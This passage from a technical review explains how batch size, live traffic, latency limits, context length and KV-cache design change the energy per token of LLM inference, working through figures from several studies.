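Batching does not change the length of an answer, so for the same set of requests, energy per request falls by the same factor as energy per token. Vellaisamy and colleagues caution that the size of the effect depends on the lengths of the requests and on the hardware. A 300-token answer from the dense 70-billion-parameter model took 2.75 Wh of GPU energy when the request ran alone. Dividing that by the average factor of 6.6 gives an estimate of 0.42 Wh for a full server, but the lowest and highest factors in the test would give 0.95 Wh and 0.15 Wh. Yang and Armour present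 the result as a measure of sensitivity to batching on one server, not as a penalty that applies everywhere.

### From small batches to large ones

Yang and Armour compared two points. Chung and colleagues varied the batch limit step by step, which shows how energy per token changes between a small batch and the largest that fits in memory. Larger batches cut energy per token by a factor of 3 to 5, while power, throughput and the time between tokens all rose.

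Two MoE models in the plots behaved differently at large batch sizes. When DeepSeek R1 answered hard science questions on eight B200 GPUs, its energy per token was still falling at the largest batch that fitted in memory. Its throughput rose almost in proportion to the batch size, which means that the step barely lengthened and the fixed part W still dominated. Qwen 3 Coder 30B A3B, a much smaller model with about 3 billion active parameters, was tested on code completion on a single B200. Its energy per token levelled off near a batch size of 512, and further requests added less and less throughput.

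DeepSeek R1's energy per token was still falling as batch size grew when the test machine ran out of memory. For such a model, the lowest energy measured in a full-load benchmark depends partly on the machine's memory, and a machine with more room for caches could have used less energy per token. Extra memory would have made little difference for Qwen 3 Coder.

In conversation, the dense Qwen 3 32B used 0.151 J per token at a batch limit of 512. The same study measured 0.209 J at a limit of 128, so quadrupling the limit cut the energy per token by 28%. If the power was the same in both cases, W ÷ b + H implies a minimum of about 0.13 J, so even an unlimited batch would save only about another 13%. This is a rough estimate from two points, but it suggests that the model was already close to this minimum at a limit of 512.

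### Why the two studies give different factors

The reduction of 3 to 5 times and Yang and Armour's 6.6 cover different ranges of batch size, so the smaller figure doesn't necessarily mean a weaker effect. Yang and Armour started from a single request. The smallest batches that Chung and colleagues report, in a comparison of number formats, are between 8 and 16, and the related controller of Liang and colleagues also goes no lower than 8.

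A sweep that begins at 8 requests misses the steepest drop in energy per token. In the first worked example, going from 1 request to 8 cuts energy per token by a factor of 4.3, and going from 8 to 128 cuts it by only 1.5. In the second, the factors are 6.2 and 5.0. A reduction of 3 to 5 times is therefore plausible for a server that was already handling several requests, but it would be a mistake to use it to correct a benchmark that ran one request at a time. Starting the sweep at one request would almost certainly have given a larger factor, though how much larger is hard to say for MoE models, because a single request reads so few of the experts.

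The upper ends differ as well. Yang and Armour let vLLM set the batch size, and long answers to mathematics and programming problems may have kept it well below the limit. Chung and colleagues tested a range of batch-size limits on B200s, which have more than twice the memory per GPU. Their code-completion task also involves much shorter answers than their science questions, so more requests fit in memory and each request's cache is quicker to read.

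Yang and Armour also spread every model on that server over all eight H100s, including models with only 12 billion active parameters. This makes the fixed part of each step long compared with the useful work, which especially raises the energy of a single request. Chung and colleagues ran Qwen 3 Coder on one GPU, so no time was spent waiting for other GPUs. Part of the 6.6 may therefore come from running one request on a machine built for many. A single-request test on one GPU, like most of those in AI Energy Score, could show a smaller gap.

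## How traffic and latency limits decide the batch size

A full-load benchmark always has another request ready when one finishes, while a live service has only the requests its users send. Requests arrive at irregular times, vary in length and finish at different times. The operator can set a maximum batch size, but traffic determines how much of it the server uses.

### Static and continuous batching

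*Energy Considerations of Large Language Model Inference and Efficiency Optimizations* (Fernandez, Na and colleagues, 2025) compares the lengths of requests in three records of real use. In conversations on Microsoft's Azure cloud, the median prompt had 928 tokens and the median answer had 41, but one answer in a hundred had about 700 tokens or more. Azure's coding requests had longer prompts (a median of 1,930 tokens) and shorter answers (a median of 8).

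With static batching, a server collects a group of requests and runs it until the longest answer is complete. Continuous batching instead fills each vacated place at the next step. Suppose a server can hold two requests at once and four arrive:

| Request | Arrives | Answer | Static batching | Continuous batching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Before step 1 | 8 tokens | Steps 1–8 | Steps 1–8 |
| B | Before step 1 | 2 tokens | Steps 1–2 | Steps 1–2 |
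| C | During step 2 | 3 tokens | Steps 9–11 | Steps 3–5 |
| D | During step 4 | 3 tokens | Steps 9–11 | Steps 6–8 |

Both methods generate 16 tokens. Static batching takes 11 steps, with 1.45 requests in progress on average, and continuous batching takes 8 steps with both places always full. In such small batches, a step uses almost the same energy whether it generates one token or two, so continuous batching uses about 27% less energy. Request C also finishes after step 5 instead of step 11. The example ignores prefill, and in a real server, prefilling C's prompt can delay A.

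Static batching also wastes prefill energy on padding. If one prompt has 1,000 tokens and another has 200, the server pads the second to 1,000 and processes 2,000 positions for 1,200 real tokens. *Understanding Efficiency* measured this waste with Llama 3.1 8B. As the batch grew, prefill energy per real input token rose steadily, while prefill energy per processed token, including padding, stayed constant. For prefill and decode together, energy per real input token was lowest in batches of 2 requests and nearly 25% higher in batches of 16.

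Yet the same experiment found that energy per output token kept falling as the batch grew. For a fixed set of requests, the two measures must rise and fall together because the token counts do not change. The difference may come from how the researchers averaged over batches, so the finding that a batch size of 2 is best is doubtful. The padding effect in prefill is easier to trust because it follows directly from the extra positions.

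In practice, continuous batching may reduce energy use by less than 27%. Fernandez and colleagues compared online serving, where continuous batching replaces finished requests with new ones, with offline processing in fixed batches. Online serving used up to 5% less energy with large batches, but with small ones the scheduling overhead outweighed the benefit. They note that their test requests came from a single dataset and varied less in length than real traffic, so the experiment understates the saving.

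### The energy cost of fast responses

Larger batches save energy but slow down each user's answer. *AdaptShift* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports step times for Qwen3-14B on an NVIDIA H20 GPU with about 2,000 tokens of context per request. A step took 14.2 ms with 8 requests in progress and 42.8 ms with 64. Each user therefore received 70 tokens per second in the small batch and 23 in the large one, while the server's total output rose from about 560 to 1,500 tokens per second.

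With 8 requests, each step used 5.80 J, or 0.73 J per token, at an implied power of 408 W. At the same power, each token in the batch of 64 would use 0.27 J, a saving of a factor of 2.7. The GPU probably draws somewhat more power with 64 requests, so the real saving is a little smaller.

Providers usually limit both the time to the first token and the time between later tokens. Cui and colleagues used a limit of 50 ms per token. A straight line through their two step times suggests that the H20 could process about 78 requests at once within that limit, but only 19 with a 20 ms limit. At 408 W, the faster service would use about 60% more energy per token (0.43 J against 0.26 J).

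A tight latency limit can make a newer GPU use more energy per token than an older one. Chung and colleagues looked for the lowest-energy configuration under limits of 50, 100 and 250 ms per token. The B200 used less energy than the older H100 in 88% of comparisons. But at 50 ms, a single B200 could run only 64 requests to Qwen 3 30B A3B Thinking at once, and it used 53% more energy per token than two H100s running 128. The two H100s split the work of each step, which left time for a larger batch.

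Some methods that speed up answers save energy only in small batches. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together in one pass. Fernandez and colleagues found that speculative decoding cut energy use by up to 29% in batches of 16 or fewer. In a batch of 128, it raised energy use by about 26%, because the GPU had little spare capacity for checking drafts that might be wrong.

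### What a quiet hour does to the batch

A formula from queueing theory, known as Little's law, connects traffic to batch size:

average requests in progress = arrival rate × average time in the server

Suppose that every answer from the H20 server has 300 tokens, and ignore prefill. With 64 requests in progress, an answer takes 300 × 42.8 ms, or 12.8 seconds. With 8, it takes 4.3 seconds. The arrival rates that would keep the batch at those sizes are then:

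busy hour: 5.0 requests per second × 12.8 s = 64 requests in progress

quiet hour: 1.9 requests per second × 4.3 s = 8 requests in progress

Traffic falls by a factor of 2.7, but the batch shrinks by a factor of 8 because each request also finishes sooner when it shares the server with fewer others. Energy per token rises from about 0.27 J to 0.73 J, although the model, the GPU and the requests are the same.

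At 0.2 requests per second, an answer would take about 3.2 seconds, and an average of 0.6 requests would be in progress. If users send requests independently, the GPU is idle about half the time, and most of its decode steps serve a single request. The batch limit makes no difference at this traffic level.

### Separating software from timing

*Understanding Efficiency* reports that better serving cut energy per request by a factor of about 100, compared with handling one request at a time in the Transformers library. The researchers ran Llama 3.1 8B on H100s with TGI, a Hugging Face serving program that uses continuous batching. They sent it 10,000 requests, with random delays in some runs and fixed intervals of 50, 300 or 500 ms in others. Prompts had 200 to 4,000 tokens, and answers usually had 10 to 300.

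| Serving method | Energy per request | Reduction from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers, one request at a time | 0.12 Wh | |
| TGI, requests in bursts | 0.0096 Wh | 12.5 times |
| TGI, one request every 500 ms | 0.0011 Wh | 8.7 times |

The number format may account for part of the first reduction. TGI ran in bfloat16, which takes two bytes per number. The paper describes the baseline as bfloat16 in one place and as float32, which takes four bytes, in another. If the baseline was bfloat16, the format contributed nothing. If it was float32, the format could explain at most a factor of 4, because in the paper's tests, changing from float32 to a 16-bit format cut prefill energy by no more than that and left decode energy almost unchanged. At least a factor of 3 would then be due to TGI, which combines continuous batching with faster code. The experiment does not separate their effects.

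The second reduction, which the paper attributes to regular arrivals, is hard to reconcile with the GPU's idle power. Using 0.0011 Wh, or 4 J, every 500 ms is an average of 8 W, but the same paper puts the idle power of an H100 at about 120 W. An idle H100 would use 60 J, or 0.017 Wh, between requests, which is more than the burst result. Either the measurement left out the energy used between requests, or the requests arrived much faster than the paper describes.

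By Little's law, only a few requests would be in progress at once at two requests per second, because a model of this size would finish most answers within a second or two. A burst would fill the batch far better, which is another reason to doubt the paper's argument that regular spacing produces better batches. The factor of 12.5 could plausibly be the combined effect of batching and software, and perhaps precision, but the further factor of 8.7 is not good evidence that timing saves energy.

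Fernandez and colleagues tested software on realistic request lengths but ignored when requests arrived. They sorted the requests in each record by length and estimated the energy of processing them on an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, in the largest batches that fitted in memory. Compared with unoptimized PyTorch, vLLM used 72% less energy for the Azure conversations and 73% less for BurstGPT, a record of shorter chatbot requests. It used only 38% less for Azure coding, because coding requests are mostly prompt and prefill already uses the GPU fairly well.

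These savings correspond to factors of 3.6, 3.7 and 1.6, which are smaller than the factor of 12.5 partly because PyTorch was also processing batches. Even vLLM used 27% to 64% more energy than the theoretical minimum, which assumes the GPU always calculates at its rated speed. The simulation also assumed that all the requests were available in advance, as in a full-load benchmark, so a live service with gaps in its traffic would be less energy-efficient.

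### How busy production servers are

Traffic to large services follows working hours. *DynamoLLM* (Stojkovic, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined a week of requests to two Azure services. The conversation service's peak load was 1.7 times its average and 3.3 times its lowest. The coding service's peak was 2.8 times its average and 34.6 times its lowest, because few people used it at night or at weekends.

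Operators usually keep enough servers running for the peak, since adding a server with eight H100s takes six to eight minutes. If a fixed fleet were just large enough for the peak, its average load would be 59% of peak for conversation and 36% for coding.

Even peak load is often below what the hardware can handle, because operators keep spare capacity to limit delays. *ConServe* (2024) tested Llama 3.1 8B on an H100 and found that about 5,000 tokens per second was a good balance between GPU use and the wait for the first token. At a more typical 2,000 tokens per second, over 70% of the GPU's capacity was idle. The GPU could therefore have handled more than 6,600 tokens per second, so a peak load of 5,000 used no more than three quarters of its capacity.

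A very popular service can still run large batches. Atlas Cloud, a hosting company, reproduces a statement in which DeepSeek described 24 hours of its own traffic in February 2025. DeepSeek's servers generated 168 billion tokens, at an average of 20 to 22 tokens per second for each answer. Little's law, applied to tokens, gives the number of answers in progress:

168 billion tokens ÷ 86,400 s = 1.94 million tokens per second

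1.94 million ÷ 21 tokens per second per answer ≈ 93,000 answers in progress

DeepSeek used an average of about 227 servers with eight GPUs each, so each server had roughly 410 answers in progress, or 51 per GPU. If some servers handled only prefill, the others had more. This is much closer to a full-load benchmark than to a single-request one.

Services that host many models have a harder time filling a batch. In *A Year in LLM Serving*, Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) published a year of traffic data from Chutes, a platform for open models and models that users upload. The data cover 6.12 billion requests to 9,174 models, over half of them private. The platform received about 190 requests per second overall, but many models received very few requests. For most models, requests came in bursts, and busy and quiet periods tended to last. The median answer also shrank over the year from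 a few hundred tokens to fewer than 100. Shorter answers finish sooner, which makes the batch smaller even if requests arrive at the same rate.

Records from other platforms show how idle an individual model can be. *C2CServe* (2026) analysed three weeks of requests to 89 models at Alibaba and found that the median active model received no requests in 96% of the hours. *Prism* (Yu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) found that the 16 models in a month of traffic at Novita AI, another provider, were idle over 70% of the time on average. An operator who reserves GPUs for each of these models gets small batches and long periods with no batch.

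### Matching servers and clock speeds to the load

When traffic is low, an operator can concentrate it on fewer servers. For example, suppose two H20 servers each receive 1.9 requests per second and run a batch of 8. If one of them took all the traffic, its batch would grow to about 27 and its step time would be 24 ms, based on the straight line through the measured step times. That is well within a 50 ms limit. Energy per token would fall by about half, and the second server would be free for other work.

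DeepSeek does something similar at night, when it moves servers from answering requests to research and training. It used 227 servers on average, 82% of the day's peak of 278. Because new servers take minutes to start, an operator has to predict demand. *SageServe* (2025) forecasts the load and adjusts the number of running copies of each model. In a test on a week of production traffic, with over 10 million requests to four models, this cut GPU-hours by 25%. Yu and colleagues instead let several models share GPUs and move memory between the models as demand changes, which cut costs by more than half with the same response times.

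Another option is to slow the GPU's clock, which lowers power but lengthens each step. Cui and colleagues showed that the most energy-efficient clock speed depends on traffic. For Qwen3-14B on the H20, energy per request was lowest at 690 MHz with 3 requests per second and at about 1,140 MHz with 8. Below those speeds, the GPU took so much longer to do the work that total energy rose.

With a batch of 8, lowering the clock from 1,590 to 1,140 MHz lengthened a decode step from 14.2 to 17.1 ms and cut its energy by 19%. But a new clock speed takes effect after a median of 9 ms on the H20 and 23 ms on the newer GB200, about as long as a decode step. If the batch changes after one step, the estimated saving drops to 7%. Cui and colleagues' controller therefore lowers the clock only when it predicts that the load will last long enough, and raises it immediately when responses might become too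 slow.

In a replay of 2,000 requests each from Azure and Alibaba on three types of GPU, the controller used 20% to 40% less GPU energy than NVIDIA's default settings, and almost as many requests per second met the latency limits. Saving more energy caused more requests to miss the limits. In one test, a smaller safety margin raised the energy saving from 29% to 33%, but the share of requests that missed the per-token limit rose from 0.35% to 11.5%.

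Reported savings from other systems are in a similar range. *GreenLLM* (2025), which also controls the clock, saved 10% to 34% on traffic from the same two companies. *BEAM*, which adjusts the clock and batching together, used up to 51% less GPU energy than vLLM. Stojkovic and colleagues saved 53% by changing the number of servers, the number of GPUs per model and the clock. Their system treats short and long requests separately, so that a few long ones do not force every GPU to run fast. These percentages can't be used to rank the systems, because they were measured against different baselines and on different traffic.

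A small batch uses less energy per token at a slower clock, but the batch size doesn't change. On the H20, the slower clock reduces energy from 0.73 J to 0.59 J per token with 8 requests in progress, which is still about twice the estimate for 64 requests at the faster clock. An operator with enough traffic saves more energy by moving it onto fewer servers, which then run larger batches.

### Deployments with few users

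While a server is processing requests, its energy per token normally lies between the single-request and full-load figures for the same model and hardware. DeepSeek's own service was probably near the full-load figure. A private copy of a model that serves a company's small staff can be near the single-request figure, because requests rarely overlap and there is no other traffic to batch them with.

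If the GPUs stay on between requests, energy per request can exceed the single-request figure. In Yang and Armour's single-request test, a 300-token answer from a dense 70-billion-parameter model took about 3 seconds and 2.75 Wh on eight H100s. If one such request arrived every minute, the GPUs would be idle for the other 57 seconds and use another 15.4 Wh at the idle power Vadari measured. Each answer would then account for about 18 Wh of GPU energy, between six and seven times the benchmark figure. At about one request every 13 seconds, the idle energy would equal the energy used to produce the answer.

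## Why each token costs more as the context grows

Batch size depends on GPU memory as well as traffic, because every request in progress needs memory for its KV cache.

A longer context raises the energy used per token in two ways. The GPU reads more cached data for the request at every decode step. The larger caches also mean that fewer requests fit in memory at once, so each request accounts for a larger share of the energy used to read the weights and of the GPUs' static power. A single-request benchmark can measure the first effect but not the second, because its batch size is always 1.

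### How large the cache gets

For a model with ordinary attention in every layer:

KV bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per value

The 2 stands for the key and the value. KV heads are the separate sets of keys and values that a layer stores, and the head dimension is how many numbers each key or value contains. Pizzini Cavagna, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Determining Energy Efficiency Sweet Spots in Production LLM Inference*, another version of their *SweetSpot* study, list Llama 3.1 8B with 32 layers and 32 attention heads of 128 numbers each. Every four heads share one set of keys and values, which leaves 8 KV heads. At two bytes per value:

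2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes per token

Llama-3-70B's cache takes 327,680 bytes per token. The cache size of one request is the bytes per token times the context length. The number of requests that fit is the memory left after the weights (16 GB and 140 GB), divided by that cache size. K stands for 1,024 tokens.

| Context | Llama 3.1 8B: cache per request | Requests that fit on one H100 | Llama-3-70B: cache per request | Requests that fit on eight H100s |
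|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 0.54 GB | 119 | 1.3 GB | 372 |
| 128K | 17 GB | 3 | 43 GB | 11 |
| 1M | 137 GB | 0 | 344 GB | 1 |

Real servers fit somewhat fewer requests because they also need working memory. The last row is hypothetical for these models, but *MosaicKV* (Qiang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) lists several commercial models that accept 1M tokens. It also reports that attention takes up 84.7% of the time between tokens for Llama 3.1 8B at 128K, and 97.9% at 1M. At such lengths, the GPU spends far more time on the cache than on the weights.

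### One long request against a full server

An H100 needs 4.8 ms to read the weights of Llama 3.1 8B once. A 4K cache adds 0.16 ms to that and a 128K cache adds 5.1 ms. Dividing the step time by the number of requests gives the GPU time per token:

| Requests in progress | 4K context | 128K context | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 ms | 9.9 ms | 2.0 times |
| As many as fit (119 or 3) | 0.20 ms | 6.7 ms | 34 times |

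In a single-request benchmark, the longer context would double the GPU time per token, while on a full server it multiplies that time by 34. Energy on the full server would rise less than time, because a GPU handling three requests draws less power than one handling 119. Based on the power curve in *The 1/W Law*, energy would rise by a factor of about 18, although that curve depends only on the number of requests, not their length.

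The gap between one request and a full server also narrows as the context grows. With a 4K context, a lone request takes 25 times as much GPU time per token as a full batch. At 128K it takes only 1.5 times as much, because the full batch has just three requests. A lone request at 4K takes less GPU time per token (4.9 ms) than a full server at 128K (6.7 ms). A single-request benchmark with short prompts can therefore overstate the energy per token of a busy chat service and understate that of a service with very long contexts.

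Bagchi, Pietrak and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking KV Caching for LLM Decode*, measured the energy needed to read a longer cache, as a baseline for an optical chip they propose. They ran the attention step of Meta's OPT-175B for one request with a 32K context. Each layer used about 5.8 microjoules per earlier token on an A100, an H200 and a B200, even though the B200's memory is four times as fast as the A100's. Each layer reads 24,576 bytes per earlier token, so reading a gigabyte of cache takes about 0.24 J.

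Niu and colleagues' fitted formula gives nearly the same result, 0.22 J per gigabyte of cache, of which 0.04 J is for the 0.3 ms that an H100 takes to read it. At 0.24 J per gigabyte, reading the cache of Llama 3.1 8B would take 0.13 J per token at a context of 4K tokens and 4.1 J at 128K. Batching does little to reduce this energy.

Energy use increases linearly with context length. *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Qwen3 30B on the GB10 desktop system with contexts of up to 32,672 tokens. When the server had already cached the prompt, each additional token of context added 0.0023 J to the energy of the call.

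### Chat and reasoning on the same GPU

Long answers lengthen the context even when the prompt is short. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) gives the number of cached tokens that a server reads over a whole answer:

cached tokens read = answer × prompt + answer × (answer − 1) ÷ 2

With a 300-token prompt, generating a 627-token answer involves about 384,000 reads of earlier tokens, and generating a 7,035-token answer involves about 26.9 million. The longer answer has 11 times as many tokens but needs 70 times as many reads.

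Those are the average answer lengths that Chung and colleagues recorded for Qwen 3 32B on one B200, in conversation and on hard science questions with reasoning. Their results separate most of the effect of a longer cache from that of a smaller batch:

| | Conversation | Reasoning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 627 tokens | 7,035 tokens | 11 |
| Energy per token at a batch limit of 128 | 0.209 J | 0.312 J | 1.5 |
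| Largest batch limit | 512 | 128 | 0.25 |
| Energy per token at the largest limit | 0.151 J | 0.312 J | 2.1 |
| Energy per answer | 95 J | 2,192 J | 23 |

At the same batch limit, reasoning used 1.5 times as much energy per token as conversation. The remaining factor of 1.4 comes from the higher batch limit possible with conversation.

The comparison does not fully separate the effect of context length from that of batch size, because a batch limit is only a maximum. Qwen 3 32B stores 262,144 bytes per token, so a request halfway through a 7,035-token answer has a cache of about 0.92 GB, not counting the prompt. The weights leave 116 GB of the B200's 180 GB of memory free, which is enough for about 126 such requests before allowing for prompts or working memory. The reasoning test therefore probably ran fewer requests than its limit of 128 at times, and part of the factor of 1.5 may come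 from a smaller batch.

On the busy server, a reasoning token used more than twice as much energy as a chat token, but a single-request benchmark would have shown almost none of this difference. The average context is about 3,200 tokens longer in the reasoning task, which adds 0.84 GB to the 64 GB of weights that the GPU reads for each token. With one request in progress, the GPU would read only 1.3% more data for a reasoning token than for a chat token.

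### Late tokens in long answers

Yang and Armour observed the same change within individual test runs. They reran four reasoning models with output caps of up to 128K tokens, on an RTX 5090 or eight H100s. Each token in the last 8K of output took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as a token in the first 8K.

Memory appears to be the main cause, based on the server logs. The KV cache stayed nearly full throughout, while the number of requests in progress fell to 19% to 37% of its starting value. Throughput fell by about as much, to 19% to 46%, so each step took roughly as long as before but produced far fewer tokens. Power stayed at 78% to 94% of its initial level, so each token used more energy.

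Late tokens seem to use more energy mainly because a few long requests occupied the memory that many short ones had used, which left room for fewer requests in the batch. The cache stayed nearly full as the batch shrank. If the batch had shrunk only because the shorter answers had finished near the end of the test, the cache would have emptied too.

Raising the cap above 32K tokens improved the models' scores on the AIME 2026 mathematics problems by 7 to 25 percentage points, but used 1.1 to 6.1 times as much energy. An energy-per-token figure measured on short answers would underestimate the energy used per extra token.

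### The 1/W law

In *The 1/W Law*, Chen and colleagues propose the general rule that tokens per joule halve each time the context window doubles. Here W is the context window, not the weight-reading time W in the earlier decode-step formula. They derived the rule from calculated step times and published power measurements, and ran no new hardware experiments.

Suppose that the caches fill the GPUs' memory and every request reserves a full window. Doubling the window halves the number of requests that fit, but each cache takes twice as long to read, so each step takes the same time as before. The server then generates half as many tokens per second at nearly the same power.

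For Llama 3.1 70B on H100s, they calculate:

| Context window | Requests | Power | Tokens per joule, as published | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2K | 512 | 598 W | 35.0 | |
| 4K | 256 | 593 W | 17.6 | 1.99 times |
| 8K | 128 | 583 W | 8.97 | 1.96 times |
| 16K | 64 | 557 W | 4.69 | 1.91 times |
| 32K | 32 | 507 W | 2.58 | 1.82 times |
| 64K | 16 | 435 W | 1.50 | 1.72 times |
| 128K | 8 | 369 W | 0.88 | 1.70 times |

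The paper describes the halving of tokens per joule as exact, but in its table the factor shrinks from about 2.0 to 1.7. Throughput halves in every row, but tokens per joule fall more slowly at long windows because, under the power curve, a GPU handling 8 requests draws much less power than one handling 512. Over the whole table, throughput falls 64-fold and tokens per joule fall 40-fold. The curve has power falling to 87% as requests drop from 128 to 32, which is within the range Yang and Armour measured.

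The absolute values appear to be eight times too high. If requests have filled half of their window on average, the constants from *inference-fleet-sim* (4.0 ms, plus 0.32 ms per request at 8K) reproduce the published figure:

step time: 4.0 + 0.16 × 128 = 24.5 ms

throughput: 128 ÷ 0.0245 s ≈ 5,230 tokens per second

tokens per joule: 5,230 ÷ 583 W = 8.97

The same calculation reproduces the other rows. But 583 W is the power of one GPU, and eight GPUs generate those tokens. Counting the power of all eight gives 1.12 tokens per joule, or 0.89 J per token.

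The ratios are safer to use than the values themselves, because dividing every row by eight doesn't change them. Other inputs in the paper also need checking. For example, it says eight H100s can hold Llama 3.1 405B in a 16-bit format with room for one request, but the weights alone would take up 810 GB and the GPUs have 640 GB in total.

### Configured window or actual length

The rule applies when each request reserves memory for the longest context the server allows, but modern serving programs don't reserve memory this way. vLLM uses PagedAttention, which divides the cache into small blocks and assigns them as a request grows. A server with a 64K-token window that receives only 2K-token requests can therefore hold about as many as a server with a 2K-token window, which is 512 instead of 16 in the table.

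With this kind of memory allocation, energy per token depends on how long the requests actually are. Yang and Armour's vLLM tests support this. Energy per token rose by a factor of 2.0 to 4.9 as the answers grew, even though the configured window stayed the same throughout each run.

The results also suggest that tokens per joule fall more slowly than the 1/W rule predicts. Between the first 8K tokens of an answer and the last 8K of a 128K answer, the context grows about 30-fold. If every request in the batch had grown that much, tokens per joule should have fallen roughly 20- to 30-fold. But the batch contained requests at different stages, and not all answers reached the cap, so the average context must have grown much less. Some of the models may also store less cache per token than the formula for ordinary attention gives. The test therefore confirms that tokens per joule fall as the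 context grows, but not that they halve each time the context doubles.

The rule also applies only while memory limits the batch. In Chung and colleagues' conversation test, 512 half-finished answers would have taken up about 42 GB of the 116 GB available, plus space for the prompts, so contexts could have grown somewhat without shrinking the batch. A lightly used private server also has room for longer contexts, because low traffic keeps the batch small. There, a longer context adds little energy beyond that of the longer read.

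For a busy server with ordinary attention and full memory, a reasonable first estimate is that tokens per joule halve each time the *average actual context* doubles. The estimate can be wrong by a factor of 30 or more if it is based on the configured context window instead.

### Attention designs that shrink the cache

Model developers can reduce each term in the KV cache formula. In the original multi-head attention, every attention head has its own keys and values, while in grouped-query attention, several heads share a set. Without sharing, Llama 3.1 8B would need 524,288 bytes per token, four times its actual 131,072, so a quarter as many requests would fit in the same memory.

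Latent attention, which DeepSeek uses, stores one compressed vector per layer instead of full keys and values. For each token, DeepSeek-V3 stores 576 numbers in each of its 61 layers, which takes about 70,000 bytes at two bytes per number. That is about a fifth as much as Llama-3-70B stores, although DeepSeek-V3 has almost ten times as many weights.

Storing less data saves energy only if the GPU can rebuild the rest without much computation. Bagchi and colleagues considered storing each layer's input and recalculating the keys and values from it, which would halve the cache of a model with multi-head attention. For a model as wide as OPT-175B, a Blackwell Ultra GPU would need 121 nanoseconds per earlier token to recalculate the keys and values, 79 times as long as it takes to fetch the stored input. Latent attention avoids most of this work because the model can compare tokens in their compressed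 form.

Sliding-window attention limits a layer to the most recent tokens, so that layer's cache stops growing once the window is full. Linear attention summarizes the whole history in a fixed-size state, as *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) explains. Hybrid models combine such layers with some full-attention layers, which preserve the ability to find details in a long text. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) lists Qwen3.5, Gemma 4, gpt-oss and Kimi-K3 as hybrid models.

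In a hybrid model, only the full-attention layers add to the cache's growth once the context is long. If they make up a quarter of the layers, each further token adds a quarter as much data as it would if every layer used full attention. The energy per token still rises, but more slowly. In *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026) timed single-request decoding on three open models and found that it slowed as the cache grew. In gpt-oss-20b, only 12 layers, half of the total, contributed to the cache's growth.

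Chkir, Danish and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Energy Scaling of Large Language Model Inference Across Context Lengths*, compared attention designs on one A100 in August 2026. They measured decode energy only, with the Transformers library, and lengthened the context from 128 to 1,800 tokens. Energy per token rose as follows, with the last two columns calculated from their separate batching test:

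| Model | Attention | One request, main test | One request, batching test | Batch of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | Multi-head | 18% | 19% | 146% |
| Phi-3 Mini | Multi-head | 17% | 10% | 145% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Grouped-query | 4% | 3% | 28% |
| Mistral 7B | Grouped-query and sliding-window | 3% | 10% | 39% |

The result is clearest with a batch of 8, where the weights account for a smaller part of each token's energy than with one request, so the growing caches make more difference. Energy per token rose about 2.5-fold in the models with multi-head attention and by less than 40% in the other two. With one request, the weights and the waiting time hide most of this difference. OPT-1.3B took about 11 ms per token at every context length, although an A100 could read the model's weights in under 2 ms. The GPU could read the growing cache in time it would otherwise have spent waiting, so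 energy rose but speed hardly changed.

The small percentage increases are less reliable. For Gemma with one request and 128 tokens, the main test gives 2.33 J per token and the batching test gives 3.67 J, a gap much larger than the 3% to 4% increases the researchers attribute to context. Mistral's increase was 3% in one test and 10% in the other.

The tests also can't show what sliding-window attention saves, because the original release of Mistral 7B has a window of 4,096 tokens and the longest context tested was about 2,000. The window excluded no tokens, so Mistral's flat curve must come from grouped-query attention and from the model's large weights, which make the cache a small part of the total.

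Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues measured longer answers and much larger batches. They sent 1,000 requests with 64-token prompts to an H100 and varied the answer length. As answers grew from 256 to 4,096 tokens, the efficiency of Llama 3.2 1B, which uses grouped-query attention, fell by a factor of 2.3, from 121 to 52 tokens per joule. The efficiency of Falcon-RW 7.5B, which uses multi-head attention, fell by a factor of 8.6, from 18.8 to 2.2 tokens per joule.

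Falcon stores 18 times as much cache per token as the Llama model. An 80 GB GPU can fit about 340 Falcon requests of 320 tokens each, but only 26 of 4,160 tokens. Falcon is also the larger model and its weights leave less memory for caches, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the attention design. It still shows how much a large cache can raise energy per token on a busy server at contexts of only 4,000 tokens.

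The evidence for hybrid models at longer contexts comes from very small models. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025) calculates that a 1-billion-parameter Mamba model, which has a fixed-size state instead of ordinary attention, needs about 95% less cache than a standard model at 8K tokens. *Characterizing State Space Model and Hybrid Language Model Performance with Long Context* (2025) measured energy on an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU. At 57K tokens, the standard model Qwen2.5-0.5B used 1,492 J, compared with 613 J for the hybrid Falcon-H1-0.5B and 370 J for Mamba2-780m. Below 16K tokens, the standard model used the least energy because its software was better optimized.

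Those totals include prefill, whose attention work grows with the square of the prompt length, so they overstate how much a hybrid design saves in decode. They may still understate the saving on a busy server, where a smaller cache also leaves memory for a larger batch.

Operators can also compress the cache of an existing model. Qiang and colleagues' system keeps only the most important parts of each key and value and reads only the most relevant tokens. It cut memory use to a third and raised throughput by up to 7.3 times on an H800 GPU, with an average accuracy loss of 1.76%. They did not report energy use, but each token took less energy unless power rose as much as throughput.

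## Long prompts, cached prompts and agent sessions

A long prompt raises the energy of both prefill and each decode step. For a short question, prefill takes little energy. A coding agent may send 100,000 tokens to get 200 back, and prefill can take most of the energy unless the server reuses computation from earlier requests.

### How prefill energy grows

Prefill energy has two parts. One comes from passing every prompt token through the model's active weights, and it grows in proportion to the prompt's length. The other comes from attention, which compares about S² ÷ 2 pairs of tokens for a prompt of S tokens, so doubling the prompt's length quadruples the attention energy.

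Krupp, Calatrava-Nicolas and colleagues (2026), in *The Real Cost of Context*, measured both parts on Mistral-Small-2603, an MoE model with 119 billion weights, of which 6 billion are active. They used prompts of 10,000 to 200,000 tokens and answers of 500 to 2,000. Converted to joules, their fitted formula for the GPU energy of a single request on two H200s is

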